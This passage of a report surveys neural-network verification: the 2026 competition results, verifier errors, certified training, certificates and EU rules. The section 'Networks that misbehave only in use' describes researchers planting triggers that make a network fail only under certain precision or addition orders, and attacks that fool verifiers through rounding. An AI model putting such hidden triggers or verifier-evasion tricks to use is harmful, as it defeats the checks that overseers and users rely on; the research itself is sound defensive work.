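The 94 per cent depends heavily on which problems people submit. Almost a third of the checks come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. These networks classify sentences, for example by whether a user is asking a chatbot if it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proofs cover only the small network that takes those numbers as input. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these checks, 662 of them by finding a counterexample.

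SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, is a baseline for judging how much the advanced methods add. It runs a standard attack and then tries two methods of bounding the output in turn, without splitting the problem into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs. The winner found only 17 per cent more counterexamples but 3.6 times as many proofs. A developer who only wants to find faults could therefore get most of the benefit from SuperSimple, at least on problems like these.

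The 23 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe cover subjects such as power grids, chatbots, databases and aircraft maintenance, but none concerns credit or fairness. Some check monotonicity, the property that Equifax builds into its credit networks. Collins Aerospace, for instance, submitted networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last, and some of the checks test whether the prediction moves in the right direction when the sensor readings shift. Seven verifiers settled all 62 checks, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17.

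Proofs can be slow even for small networks. Tumlin and colleagues checked individual fairness on an income network with 50 hidden neurons. When only the protected attribute could change, a check took 0.72 seconds on average and succeeded for 87 per cent of people. When the other attributes could also vary by up to 0.10, it took 98.7 seconds on average and succeeded for 27 per cent.

### A verifier written by AI

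Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 checks with no verdict that the organisers counted as wrong. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, write in the competition report that they created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that people describe what they want and an AI writes the program. It combines several published techniques with a case-splitting solver that they describe as "maybe new".

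Vibecheck had the best or joint best score on 15 of the 24 benchmarks. The published work behind α,β-CROWN goes back to 2018. Nnenum, another verifier from Bak's group, dates back to at least 2020. It came eleventh, and 58 of its verdicts were counted as wrong.

This result suggests that programming effort is no longer a large obstacle to better verifiers. It does not show that a newcomer could do the same, since Bak has built verifiers for years and is one of the competition's organisers. The methods were also already public.

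Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network, but trusting a proof means trusting the verifier that produced it. The organisers' long-term aim is to require verifiers to write out their proofs so that another program can check them, which would make it much less important who or what wrote the verifier.

### The benchmarks nearest to driving

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six benchmarks that involve cameras, road signs or the recognition of objects.

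| Benchmark | Input values that can change | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs, binarised networks | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Reduced object detector | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Large image network | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera movement indoors | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Generated pictures of a car ahead | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

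**Road signs.** A binarised network restricts its weights, or the values its neurons pass on, to −1 and +1. This makes it small, and it needs little computing power to run in a car. The benchmark has three such networks, trained on 43 kinds of German road sign. Each has 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Two classify over 95 per cent of the German test images correctly, and the third classifies 82 per cent correctly. For three images per network, the verifiers had to determine whether the classification stays the same when each pixel value can change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, presumably out of 255.

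No verifier proved robustness in any case. Each image appears in five checks, so the 36 counterexamples must involve at least eight of the nine images. The remaining checks are difficult partly because a binarised neuron's output jumps from −1 to +1. If a verifier cannot determine which side of the jump the neuron's input is on, a tiny uncertainty in the input becomes the largest possible uncertainty in the output.

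**Object detection.** YOLO is a family of networks that draw boxes around objects in a picture and name them. The benchmark uses a version of YOLOv2 whose main component is a much smaller network than the original's. Its pictures are 52 × 52 pixels, while a frame of high-definition video has about 770 times as many pixels. The network proposes 845 boxes, and the property holds if at least one of them still identifies the object with enough confidence. This requirement is modest because the network could add false objects or misjudge the object's position and still pass.

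Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and use attention, which lets the content of each patch determine how much it draws on the others. The two in the competition have two and three layers and classify about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10's small photographs correctly. The allowed change was one brightness level out of 255. The benchmark leaves out images on which an attack succeeded or a basic verifier found a proof, so the 123 proofs out of 200 are for the harder cases.

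Another verifier, ACT, reported proving all 200. This result needs independent confirmation, because no other verifier proved more than 123 and a false proof would be hard to expose on images that have already survived an attack. The benchmark's developers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers.

VGGNet-16 classifies ordinary photographs and has 138 million parameters. The benchmark has 18 checks for it, which range from changes to a single pixel to changes to every pixel. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, and three other verifiers proved 15 or 16. These results are the strongest evidence that large networks can be verified, but the benchmark's description does not state how far each pixel may change, and the proofs mean less for safety if that limit is small.

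**Camera movement.** The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether verifiers can prove robustness to camera movement, which most robustness proofs do not cover. It uses detailed 3D scans of rooms to calculate how each pixel changes as the camera shifts or turns slightly. The verifiers then had to prove that the network still recognises the object. α,β-CROWN succeeded in 93 of 100 cases.

However, the movements are tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres forward or 0.00025 degrees. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour moves about 46 centimetres between two frames of an ordinary video camera, which is 46,000 times as far. A proof for that distance would have to cover many small steps or use much wider ranges for each pixel.

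The last benchmark in the table replaces the camera with a network that draws a picture of a car at a given distance ahead. A second network estimates the distance from that picture. The verifier treats the two as one network with only five inputs: the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. Networks in this benchmark have up to 68 million parameters, yet α,β-CROWN settled 20 of 21 checks. The proofs cover only pictures that the first network can draw, so they don't apply to street scenes it hasn't learned to produce.

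The extended track, for benchmarks with fewer votes, included 50 checks on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one check has both a reported proof and a reported counterexample. The rules allow both results when the counterexample breaks the property only within the rounding tolerance.

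### What provability costs

Developers can make a network easier to verify through certified training, which computes bounds on the network's output and penalises loose ones. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers this way for the competition and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and network | ε | Accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Undecided (%) |
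|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 2/255 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8/255 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 8/255 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet, standard | 1/255 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| TinyImageNet, wide | 1/255 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

At ε = 2/255, the standard network classifies 83.5 per cent of the images correctly, and the verifier proves local robustness for 66.0 per cent. At 8/255, the figures fall to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard classifies 94.8 per cent correctly, so a developer who wants proofs at 8/255 accepts about eight times as many errors on unaltered images as the ordinary network makes.

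Certified networks also give up a lot of accuracy compared with networks defended without proofs. RobustBench's best defended network classifies 93.7 per cent of unaltered images correctly and 73.7 per cent under attack, also at 8/255. The second figure is more than twice the certified accuracy of 35.5 per cent in the table. A future attack could lower the 73.7 per cent, whereas a correct proof guarantees a minimum. But only an attack far stronger than any now known could bring that network down to 35.5 per cent.

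Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 reached the time limit without a verdict. Together they used almost 35 days of computing. They also make it hard to compare networks. At 2/255 the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but the results don't show which is more robust, because if every undecided image were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6 per cent and the standard network 72.6.

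At 8/255, by contrast, time limits explain little of the gap between the standard network's accuracy and its certified accuracy. The gap is 21.7 percentage points, and undecided checks account for at most 1.3 of them. On the other 20.4 per cent of images, the network gives the right answer, but α,β-CROWN found a permitted change that makes it wrong, so no verifier could prove the network robust on those images.

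### The distance to networks in use

Companies rarely publish the size of the networks in their cars. One public example is Alpamayo 1, a driving model that Nvidia released in January 2026. It has about ten billion parameters, roughly 72 times as many as VGGNet-16, the largest network in the competition, but Nvidia expects carmakers to derive smaller models from it. The language models that Agarwal and colleagues tested on mortgage applications have seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion, nearly 5,000 times as many as VGGNet-16.

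The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The verifiers proved no properties of the road-sign networks, which have one or two million parameters, yet proved every property tested on VGGNet-16, which has 138 million. The size of the allowed change, the number of inputs and the type of neuron matter at least as much. A verifier still has to process the whole network, though, and large networks cause further problems.

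Memory limits the size of the network a verifier can handle. To bound a neuron with sloping lines, a verifier may need to store one coefficient for each input. For a layer of 100,000 neurons and an image with 150,528 values, this takes about 60 gigabytes, while the graphics processors in the competition had at most 24. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two techniques from the training of large models to the software behind α,β-CROWN. Both divide the data among several processors. This lets a verifier load a larger network, but it does not tighten loose bounds or reduce the number of cases to split.

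*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a formal study of attempts to explain networks from their inner workings, notes that because verification is NP-hard, verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness but remain sound.

Attention makes the bounds looser still. In an ordinary layer, the verifier multiplies an uncertain value by a fixed weight, but in an attention layer it multiplies two values that both depend on the input. If each lies between 0.9 and 1.1, their product can lie anywhere between 0.81 and 1.21. One multiplication has doubled the uncertainty, and a language model repeats this in every layer.

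*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests a new method on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers. The method checks whether findings about attention in a single layer still hold when the input changes slightly. In the second layer, with ε = 0.001, it certified 47.9 per cent of 480 queries, while CROWN, the bounding method from which α,β-CROWN developed, certified 0.2 per cent. These results concern the inner workings of an early layer, not the text that the model writes.

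*ZonoGPT: Towards an Abstract Domain for Verifying Large GPT Models* (2026), by the developers of the verifier NeuralSAT, addresses the same problem. An abstract domain is a family of simple shapes that a verifier uses to enclose all the values a layer can produce. One common shape is the zonotope, which is defined by a centre and a list of directions in which the values can move. Zonotopes can preserve some of the dependence between values that separate intervals lose, which is especially useful when a verifier multiplies uncertain numbers.

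NNV3, the new version of Vanderbilt University's verifier, extends proofs to more kinds of network, though not to much larger ones. It can handle networks that classify short videos. For one that reads a handwritten digit from four frames, it proved that seven of ten videos keep their correct label when each pixel's brightness changes by up to three levels. NNV3 can also check the effect of changes to a network's weights, which matters because companies often round the weights to make a network smaller. It proved that 69 of 100 images keep their correct label under changes about as large as those from rounding one layer of a digit network to eight bits, compared with 13 for an earlier method.

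NNV3 offers a statistical guarantee for networks too large for its proofs. Tumlin and colleagues tried this on three of the 72 checks from the object-detector benchmark. For each check, they ran the network on 9,230 random samples and computed a set of likely outputs. With at least 99.9 per cent confidence, a new random input has at least a 99.9 per cent chance of giving an output in that set. In all three cases, every output in the set satisfied the property being checked. Each check took about two minutes.

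A guarantee that covers 99.9 per cent of random inputs does not protect against someone who searches for the remaining 0.1 per cent. It may also have been unnecessary on this benchmark, since α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 checks outright. NNV3 does not yet handle attention or networks that generate text one word at a time, though its developers have started work on transformers.

Other researchers try to save time by reusing proofs. A verifier that has proved one region safe can store a box around the values at some layer k. If the values for a later check fall inside that box, the verifier can stop there. Suppose the network has L layers of equal cost and a share ρ of the checks stop early. Even if storing and comparing boxes costs nothing, the time falls only to

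1 − ρ · (L − k) / L

of what it was. With seven layers, a box at the second and half the checks stopping early, this is 64 per cent, so verification is at most 1.6 times as fast.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that the gains from reusing proofs vary widely and that reuse can slow verification down. A box has to be wide enough to include many checks but narrow enough to prove something. Their program, which decides in advance whether and where to reuse proofs, was on average 1.13 times as fast as the previous method of reuse. Such savings help someone with thousands of similar checks, but they do not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

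### Small components or whole perception networks

These results may suggest that proofs are best suited to small components with clear properties. The verifiers did best on ACAS Xu, on an aircraft taxiing controller (nine verifiers settled all 60 checks) and on the networks that predict the life of aircraft parts. In a car, the planning software that must keep it stopped for a school bus could be such a component, unless the car uses one large network to turn camera images directly into driving commands.

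Verifiers may reach large perception networks as they improve. In 2017, verifying a network with 300 neurons could take a computer days. By 2026, verifiers had proved properties of a network with 138 million parameters. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking systems, reports that researchers have also extended verification to object detection and to networks with rounded weights. If an AI can write a nearly winning verifier in two months, progress could speed up.

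Much of the growth in the size of verified networks came on checks where few inputs vary or where training had made the network easier to verify. In the certified-training results, better verifiers alone could add at most 1.3 percentage points to the standard network's certified accuracy at ε = 8/255, so developers also need networks that are both more robust and more accurate. Better verifiers could help indirectly, by letting developers train with fewer restrictions and still obtain proofs.

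The evidence so far favours the first reading. A faster verifier would still need a useful property to prove, and the properties available for perception mostly concern small pixel changes or camera movements far below a millimetre. The second reading would become much stronger if someone proved that a network of the size used in cars still detects a pedestrian when the camera moves by half a metre or fog halves the contrast.

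## Experiments in which a proof did not protect

Verifiers are programs, and they have bugs too. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 verifiers returned at least one wrong result on the regular track. Ladner and colleagues count one wrong result for the winner, α,β-CROWN; 94 for fourth-placed NeuralSAT; and 955 for Agate, an unfinished entry that came last.

| Verifier | Place | Correct verdicts | Wrong results |
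|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2,637 | 94 |
| CORA | 6 | 1,776 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 11 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 13 | 254 | 955 |

The count combines false proofs with counterexamples that were missing or did not work. A false proof could persuade a carmaker to install a faulty network, but a bad counterexample does little harm because anyone can expose it by running the network. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that spoiled the tool's counterexamples. The results fit this explanation, since on safeNLP, the sentence benchmark, Agate had 661 wrong results and α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples to 662 properties.

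NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong results, 86 on safeNLP and eight on SoundnessBench, whose developers plant hidden counterexamples. The winner, α,β-CROWN, made its only error on SoundnessBench. That error put it behind Vibecheck on the benchmark, although it had settled six more checks than Vibecheck.

The number of false proofs may be higher than these results suggest, because a false proof that no other verifier refutes earns full points.

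### Benchmarks with known answers

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the benchmark SAT ReLU so that he knew every answer in advance. He generated 100 random logic puzzles, 50 with a solution and 50 without, and turned each into a small network, much as Katz and colleagues did in their argument about NP-completeness. Each network has one input for each of its puzzle's 2 to 100 variables. The first output reaches 1 when every clause in the puzzle is true, and the second becomes positive if any input is not 0 or 1. A counterexample is therefore a solution to the puzzle, so a verifier that reports "proved" for a solvable puzzle is wrong.

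Four verifiers, including the winner and NeuralSAT, got all 100 right. SuperSimple had 14 wrong results and CORA had one. Rounding may explain some of these errors, since a solution may only just bring the outputs to their thresholds. The organisers did not yet use the known answers for scoring, but this made no difference because other verifiers found a counterexample for every solvable puzzle.

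ACT's developers use a check that takes less effort and needs no known answers. Their program runs the network on sample inputs and compares each neuron's value with the bounds that the verifier computed. If a value falls outside its bounds, the bounds are wrong. The check catches only errors that the samples reveal, and ACT still gave ten wrong results.

SobolBox relies on sampling alone, so its proofs are only well-supported guesses. On the 21 checks with generated pictures of a car ahead, it gave 19 correct verdicts and two wrong ones.

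### Checking the proof instead of the verifier

A proof certificate records a proof so that a second, much simpler program can check it. For the lending network that compares declared and documented income, the proof at ε = 0.08 had two cases. The score is at least 0.04 if the declared income is larger, and at least 0.24 if the documented income is larger. A certificate would list these two cases with their sums.

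The checker has to confirm only that the two cases cover every input and that the sums are right. It does not matter how the verifier found the cases. The checker can also avoid rounding by calculating with exact fractions, because every weight stored in a computer is a fraction.

The drawback of these certificates is their length. If a verifier splits a problem into a million cases, it has to write out a million entries, which someone has to store and check. Researchers, including NeuralSAT's developers, have published methods for producing such certificates since 2022.

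A certificate also needs an exact statement of what the verifier has proved, which the field's standard language did not provide until this year. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), version 1.0 of the language had no formal grammar, so developers of different verifiers wrote incompatible variants. It also had no formal semantics, so the exact mathematical problem that a file described was left undefined. Nobody could therefore prove that a verifier had solved the right problem, which held back work on certificates.

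Version 2.0 has a grammar and a semantics. The team also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a program that checks proofs, so developers can now write a machine-checked proof that a verifier interprets its input correctly.

ONNX, the file format for the networks themselves, also has no formal semantics. In 2024, a working group began writing one for part of the format, but it has not announced a release date. Roy and colleagues work around this by listing what any network format must define and building their language on that list.

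### How the order of additions changes a result

Even a flawless proof usually concerns the exact network, not the rounded one in use. Computers normally run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. A double-precision number has 53 binary digits. Just above 2⁵³, which is about nine quadrillion, it can represent only even whole numbers, so the computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³. The same three terms then have two different sums:

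(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

In single precision, which has 24 binary digits, the same thing happens at 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

A neuron may add up thousands of terms. The order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images processed at once. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next. For most networks, the order has a tiny effect on the output, which matters only when two answers have almost the same score.

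### Networks that misbehave only in use

Szász and colleagues showed that someone can deliberately design a network to make the effect as large as they like. They took a published digit classifier that its developers had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. They then added a few neurons that respond to the precision or the order of the additions and, when triggered, change the network's answers. The trigger depends only on the computer that runs the network, not on the image.

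The researchers built five versions. The two that respond to precision classified 98.11 per cent of the test digits correctly at one precision and 0.11 per cent at the other. The researchers tested the other three, which respond to order, in eight combinations of software library, processor and number of images processed at a time. Two of them malfunctioned in at least one combination. On a graphics processor, one version misread nearly every digit when it processed them one at a time but read 98.11 per cent correctly in groups of ten.

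The team then ran eight verifiers in ten set-ups on the first 100 test digits. The verifiers included β-CROWN, one of the methods the competition's winner is built on. Since each altered network could give wrong answers on at least one computer, a verifier passed only if it certified none of the 100 images.

| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 |
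| Order of additions, easy to detect | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 10 of 10 |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder network to luck, for instance because those verifiers happened to compute wider bounds.

The hardest network never misbehaved in any of the eight combinations. The team still counts it as a failure of the verifiers, because some possible order of additions would make it misbehave and nobody can list all the orders that a complex system might use. This is a reasonable standard for a proof, but the result is less alarming in practice because the tests never produced the misbehavior.

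The danger also depends on who supplied the network. It is greater for a carmaker that buys a network and its certificate from a supplier than for a bank that trains its own model, because the bank has little reason to plant a trigger in it. Networks without a trigger are not completely safe either. Szász and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which changing only the order of operations was enough to produce adversarial inputs.

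In 2021, Zombori and colleagues fooled verifiers by exploiting rounding errors in the optimisation software that some verifiers use. The same year, Jia and Rinard exploited differences in precision between the verifier and the deployed network. When Szász and colleagues later repeated Zombori's attack, it worked on three of the eight set-ups that could process the network.

### Ways to close the gap

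The most direct remedy is to verify the calculation that the computer will perform. If a system always adds in the same order, a verifier can follow that order with the same precision and rounding, and its bounds will hold for the running network. The proof applies only to that set-up, so a new processor or library may require a new proof. Similarly, the competition's organisers check counterexamples by running every network in one fixed version of one program, which makes the verdicts reproducible but not valid for other computers.

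Fixed-point arithmetic removes the dependence on the order of addition, as long as the total does not get too large to store. It stores each value as a whole number of small units, as a bank might store cents, and adding whole numbers is exact. Multiplication still needs rounding, but the rounding error has a known limit. Many companies already round their networks' weights to save memory, so fixed-point arithmetic may suit small devices well.

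A verifier could also allow for the worst rounding error in any order. For n numbers in double precision, a standard bound on the error of their sum is

(n − 1) · 2⁻⁵³ · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

For the three-term example, this bound is about 4. A verifier that allowed for this much error would treat the sum as anything from −3 to 5, which includes both results. For 784 terms whose sizes add up to 100, the bound is about 9 × 10⁻¹². The allowance would therefore be very small at each neuron of an ordinary network, while the enormous numbers in a planted trigger would make it large enough for the proof to fail. In single precision, the bound for 784 terms rises to about 0.005, which could add up over many layers and make true properties harder to prove.

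VNN-LIB 2.0 requires every property to declare the number type of each input and output, such as 32-bit floating point. Version 1.0 had no way to state the number type. If a verifier reasons about exact numbers when the property declares floating-point ones, a user can now see that it proves a different statement from the one in the file.

The new version also fixes a problem with fairness checks. Version 1.0 required researchers to merge the two copies of the network into a single file before verifying them, so the file they verified was not the one anyone would install.

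### Certificates for wrong answers

A proof can be correct and apply to the network in use even when the network's answer is wrong. Cullen and colleagues therefore argue that a user cannot tell from a certificate whether an attacker has already altered an image. Even their constant classifier, which gives every image the same answer, always gets a certificate.

In laboratory tests, certified accuracy guards against this, because it counts only images that the network classifies correctly. On a test with ten equally common classes, the constant classifier would have a certified accuracy of 10 per cent. The objection is stronger once the network is in use, because a car on the road has no correct label for the sign in front of it and so cannot check whether a certified answer is right.

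Even then, a certificate gives some protection. Suppose an attacker replaces the true image x₀ with an altered image x, and no pixel differs by more than δ. The car sees only x and computes a certificate with radius r. If r is at least δ, then x₀ lies inside the certified region around x, and so

L(x₀) = L(x).

The network would have given the same answer without the attack. To change the network's answer, an attacker must alter the image by more than r.

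Suppose someone changes a picture of a stop sign by 20 brightness levels and the network classifies it as a speed limit sign. A certificate with a radius of 8 levels may then be valid for the altered picture and guarantee the wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates keep the answer constant against an attacker who stays within the bound, but on the road nobody can force an attacker to do so.

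They also warn that certificates can help an attacker. A radius of 8 levels means that no smaller change will work, so the attacker can search only among larger ones. They therefore want only trusted people to see certificates.

In their view, a missing certificate is the only thing a user can reliably act on at present. Acting on it would produce many false alarms. Kaulen trained two kinds of CIFAR-10 network for proofs at 8 levels, and the standard kind has no certificate for 38 per cent of the images it classifies correctly.

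By this argument, a certificate does not show that an answer is correct, but it still shows that small changes to the input cannot turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The argument also applies to individual fairness, since a lender could pass the matched-pair check by wrongly refusing both people in every pair. It does not apply where the specification states the right answer, as it does for the collision-avoidance networks. There, a proof shows that the system gives the advice the engineers wanted.

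### Stating what the network should do

Ordinary software should not crash or write outside its own memory, whatever its purpose. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

The proofs cover 239 entry points, places where a test can feed data into a library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For each one, Claude proved that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check.

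Claude worked from specifications derived from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of random inputs and check for crashes, according to a Russian news report (OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026)). The tests already defined which part of the program to run and what counted as a failure, so they could be turned into specifications automatically by replacing "these random inputs" with "every input". The proofs total about 180 million lines. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had not found, which is strong evidence from ordinary software that extensive testing can miss faults.

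A perception network returns scores for any image, and when it misses a pedestrian, its output looks as normal as when the road is empty. There is no equivalent of a software crash to reveal the error. To define this failure, someone would need an exact rule for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Nobody can write one, because pedestrians vary in clothing, posture, distance and lighting. Such a rule would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the carmaker could use it instead of the network.

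Local robustness substitutes for the missing rule, since it needs only a person's label for one photograph. Language lacks such a rule too. For safeNLP, researchers rewrote each sentence in several ways, partly with a language model, and converted each version into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier checks the smallest box that contains these lists. Such a box can include points that match no sentence and can leave out other sentences with the same meaning.

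Conditions are easier to specify for credit models, because their inputs are named attributes such as income and sex. Researchers can write the matched-pair condition exactly, although critics dispute whether it captures fairness.

Proofs about ordinary software also require trust in the definitions, the model of the machine and the program that checks the proof, as Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. He notes that even well-known verified systems, such as the compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4, have had bugs. He wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

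The Claude proofs cover compiled code, the instructions that the processor carries out, so users do not have to trust the compiler. Users still rely on a model of the processor and of the Linux operating system. Proofs about neural networks could similarly move from the ideal network to the program that runs in the car.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec*, a post for the verification company Runtime Verification, that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and how to model it. For perception, this was already the hard part. Easier proofs will therefore help less with a pedestrian detector than with a software library, unless someone also finds better properties to prove.

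### Properties in metres instead of pixels

One way around the problem is to state the property in terms of physical quantities, as the competition's aircraft taxiing benchmark does for a controller that steers by camera. A second network generates the camera image for a given position and heading, so the verifier works with those two quantities and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The property requires the steering command to stay close to the value given by a simple formula. Verifiers proved the property in 59 of the 60 checks and refuted it in one.

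For another benchmark, developers trained a function V that is lowest at a drone's target. If every step the controller takes lowers V, the drone settles there. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 checks and found counterexamples to the other 12. A third benchmark, cersyve, tests whether a system that starts in a safe state stays in one, and covers the whole permitted range of states instead of small regions around examples. The verifiers proved six of its 12 checks and refuted the other six.

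These properties are much closer to what a passenger cares about than a limit on pixel changes. But the taxiing proofs hold only for pictures that the second network can generate, and the drone proofs use a small network that approximates how the drone moves. Engineers still have to test how well these networks match a real camera and a real drone.

Engineers could combine proof with testing for a car. A verifier might prove that the planning software stops in time whenever the reported distance to an obstacle is within two metres of the true one. Testers would then measure how often the camera system's error exceeds two metres. If they found no such error in 30,000 independent trials, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it happens at most about once in 10,000 cases. The proof would cover every case in which the error is within two metres, and the trials would give an upper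 bound on how often it is larger, provided that the trial conditions resembled the roads on which the car later drives.

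## What laws, standards and certifiers ask for

As of December 2026, none of the main European or American rules for cars, face recognition or credit requires a company to prove a property of a neural network. Most require tests, records, human oversight or monitoring, and a company may add a proof as further evidence. Aviation regulators have done the most to work out when a proof could count towards approval.

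| Rule or standard | Closest property | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Robustness | Test reports, stated accuracy, measures against attacks |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Group fairness | Checks of the data for bias, and corrections |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (voluntary) | Local robustness | A formal analysis over a stated set of inputs |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (voluntary) | Robustness, as one part of vehicle safety | A safety argument backed by tests and field data |
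| European aviation guidance | Robustness | Tests and, where the tools can cope, proofs |
| US equal credit rules since July 2026 | Individual fairness | Decisions that do not use protected attributes; accurate reasons for refusal |
| US bank guidance on models | None of these | Validation, independent review, monitoring |
| US vehicle safety law | None of these | The maker's own certification, then crash and defect reports |

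### The AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness and those that recognise faces at a distance. Software that only confirms a person's identity, such as a phone's face lock, does not count as high-risk.

The robustness rule, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Companies must state their system's accuracy in its instructions. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which companies can achieve in part through backup systems. Where appropriate, companies must also take measures against adversarial examples.

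The EU AI Act does not set a value for ε, a minimum certified accuracy or a particular test. It leaves measurement to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, calls for recorded tests under difficult or imperfect conditions.

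A proof of local robustness would be relevant evidence but not enough, because Article 15 also requires accuracy. Certified training lowers accuracy, so a company might find it easier to defend an ordinary network that makes fewer errors and is backed by extensive test reports.

Article 10 requires companies to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. European law also forbids indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. This ban is closer to group fairness than to the matched-pair check. To measure group fairness, a company has to know which group each person belongs to, but data protection law restricts the use of information such as ethnicity.

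The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, widened an exception for this purpose. A bank that has bought a credit model may now use such data to look for bias, as the model's developer already could. The bank must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and it must delete the data afterwards. The amendment does not require the bank to look for bias. The matched-pair check does not need this exception, because the verifier generates artificial applicants.

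The same amendment postponed the main duties, including Articles 10 and 15, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the listed uses, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date covers credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and biometrics, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A private lender's model already in use by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

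Makers of credit models will check their own compliance. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems might need an outside assessment. For face recognition at a distance, the Act will require two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although governments can exempt the police. The wrongful arrests in Britain and the United States suggest this human check is a weak safeguard.

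### Cars in Europe

Only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to products such as cars and aircraft, chiefly those on classification, road testing and changes to other laws. The EU intends to write requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 into vehicle law "in due course", in the words of the July amendment. It may therefore adopt a robustness rule for driving networks, but it has not done so yet.

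Until then, Europe relies on type-approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before anyone can sell it. A 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires the maker to document its safety concept and have a safety management system, which the authority audits. The authority also has the vehicle tested, and the maker must report on how the vehicle performs in use.

That regulation suggests a target of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating this by driving alone would take a maker 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years of driving day and night with a hundred cars. Approval therefore also has to rest on simulation, audits and engineering judgement. A proof could support some of that judgement, but the regulation does not require one.

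### Two international standards

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the standard closest to the work of the verifier competition. It describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. A company that follows it first defines a domain, the set of inputs it wants to cover, and then chooses a property and a criterion for meeting it. One property is stability, meaning the network's answer stays the same throughout the domain. Stability is the same as local robustness when the domain is everything within ε of one photograph.

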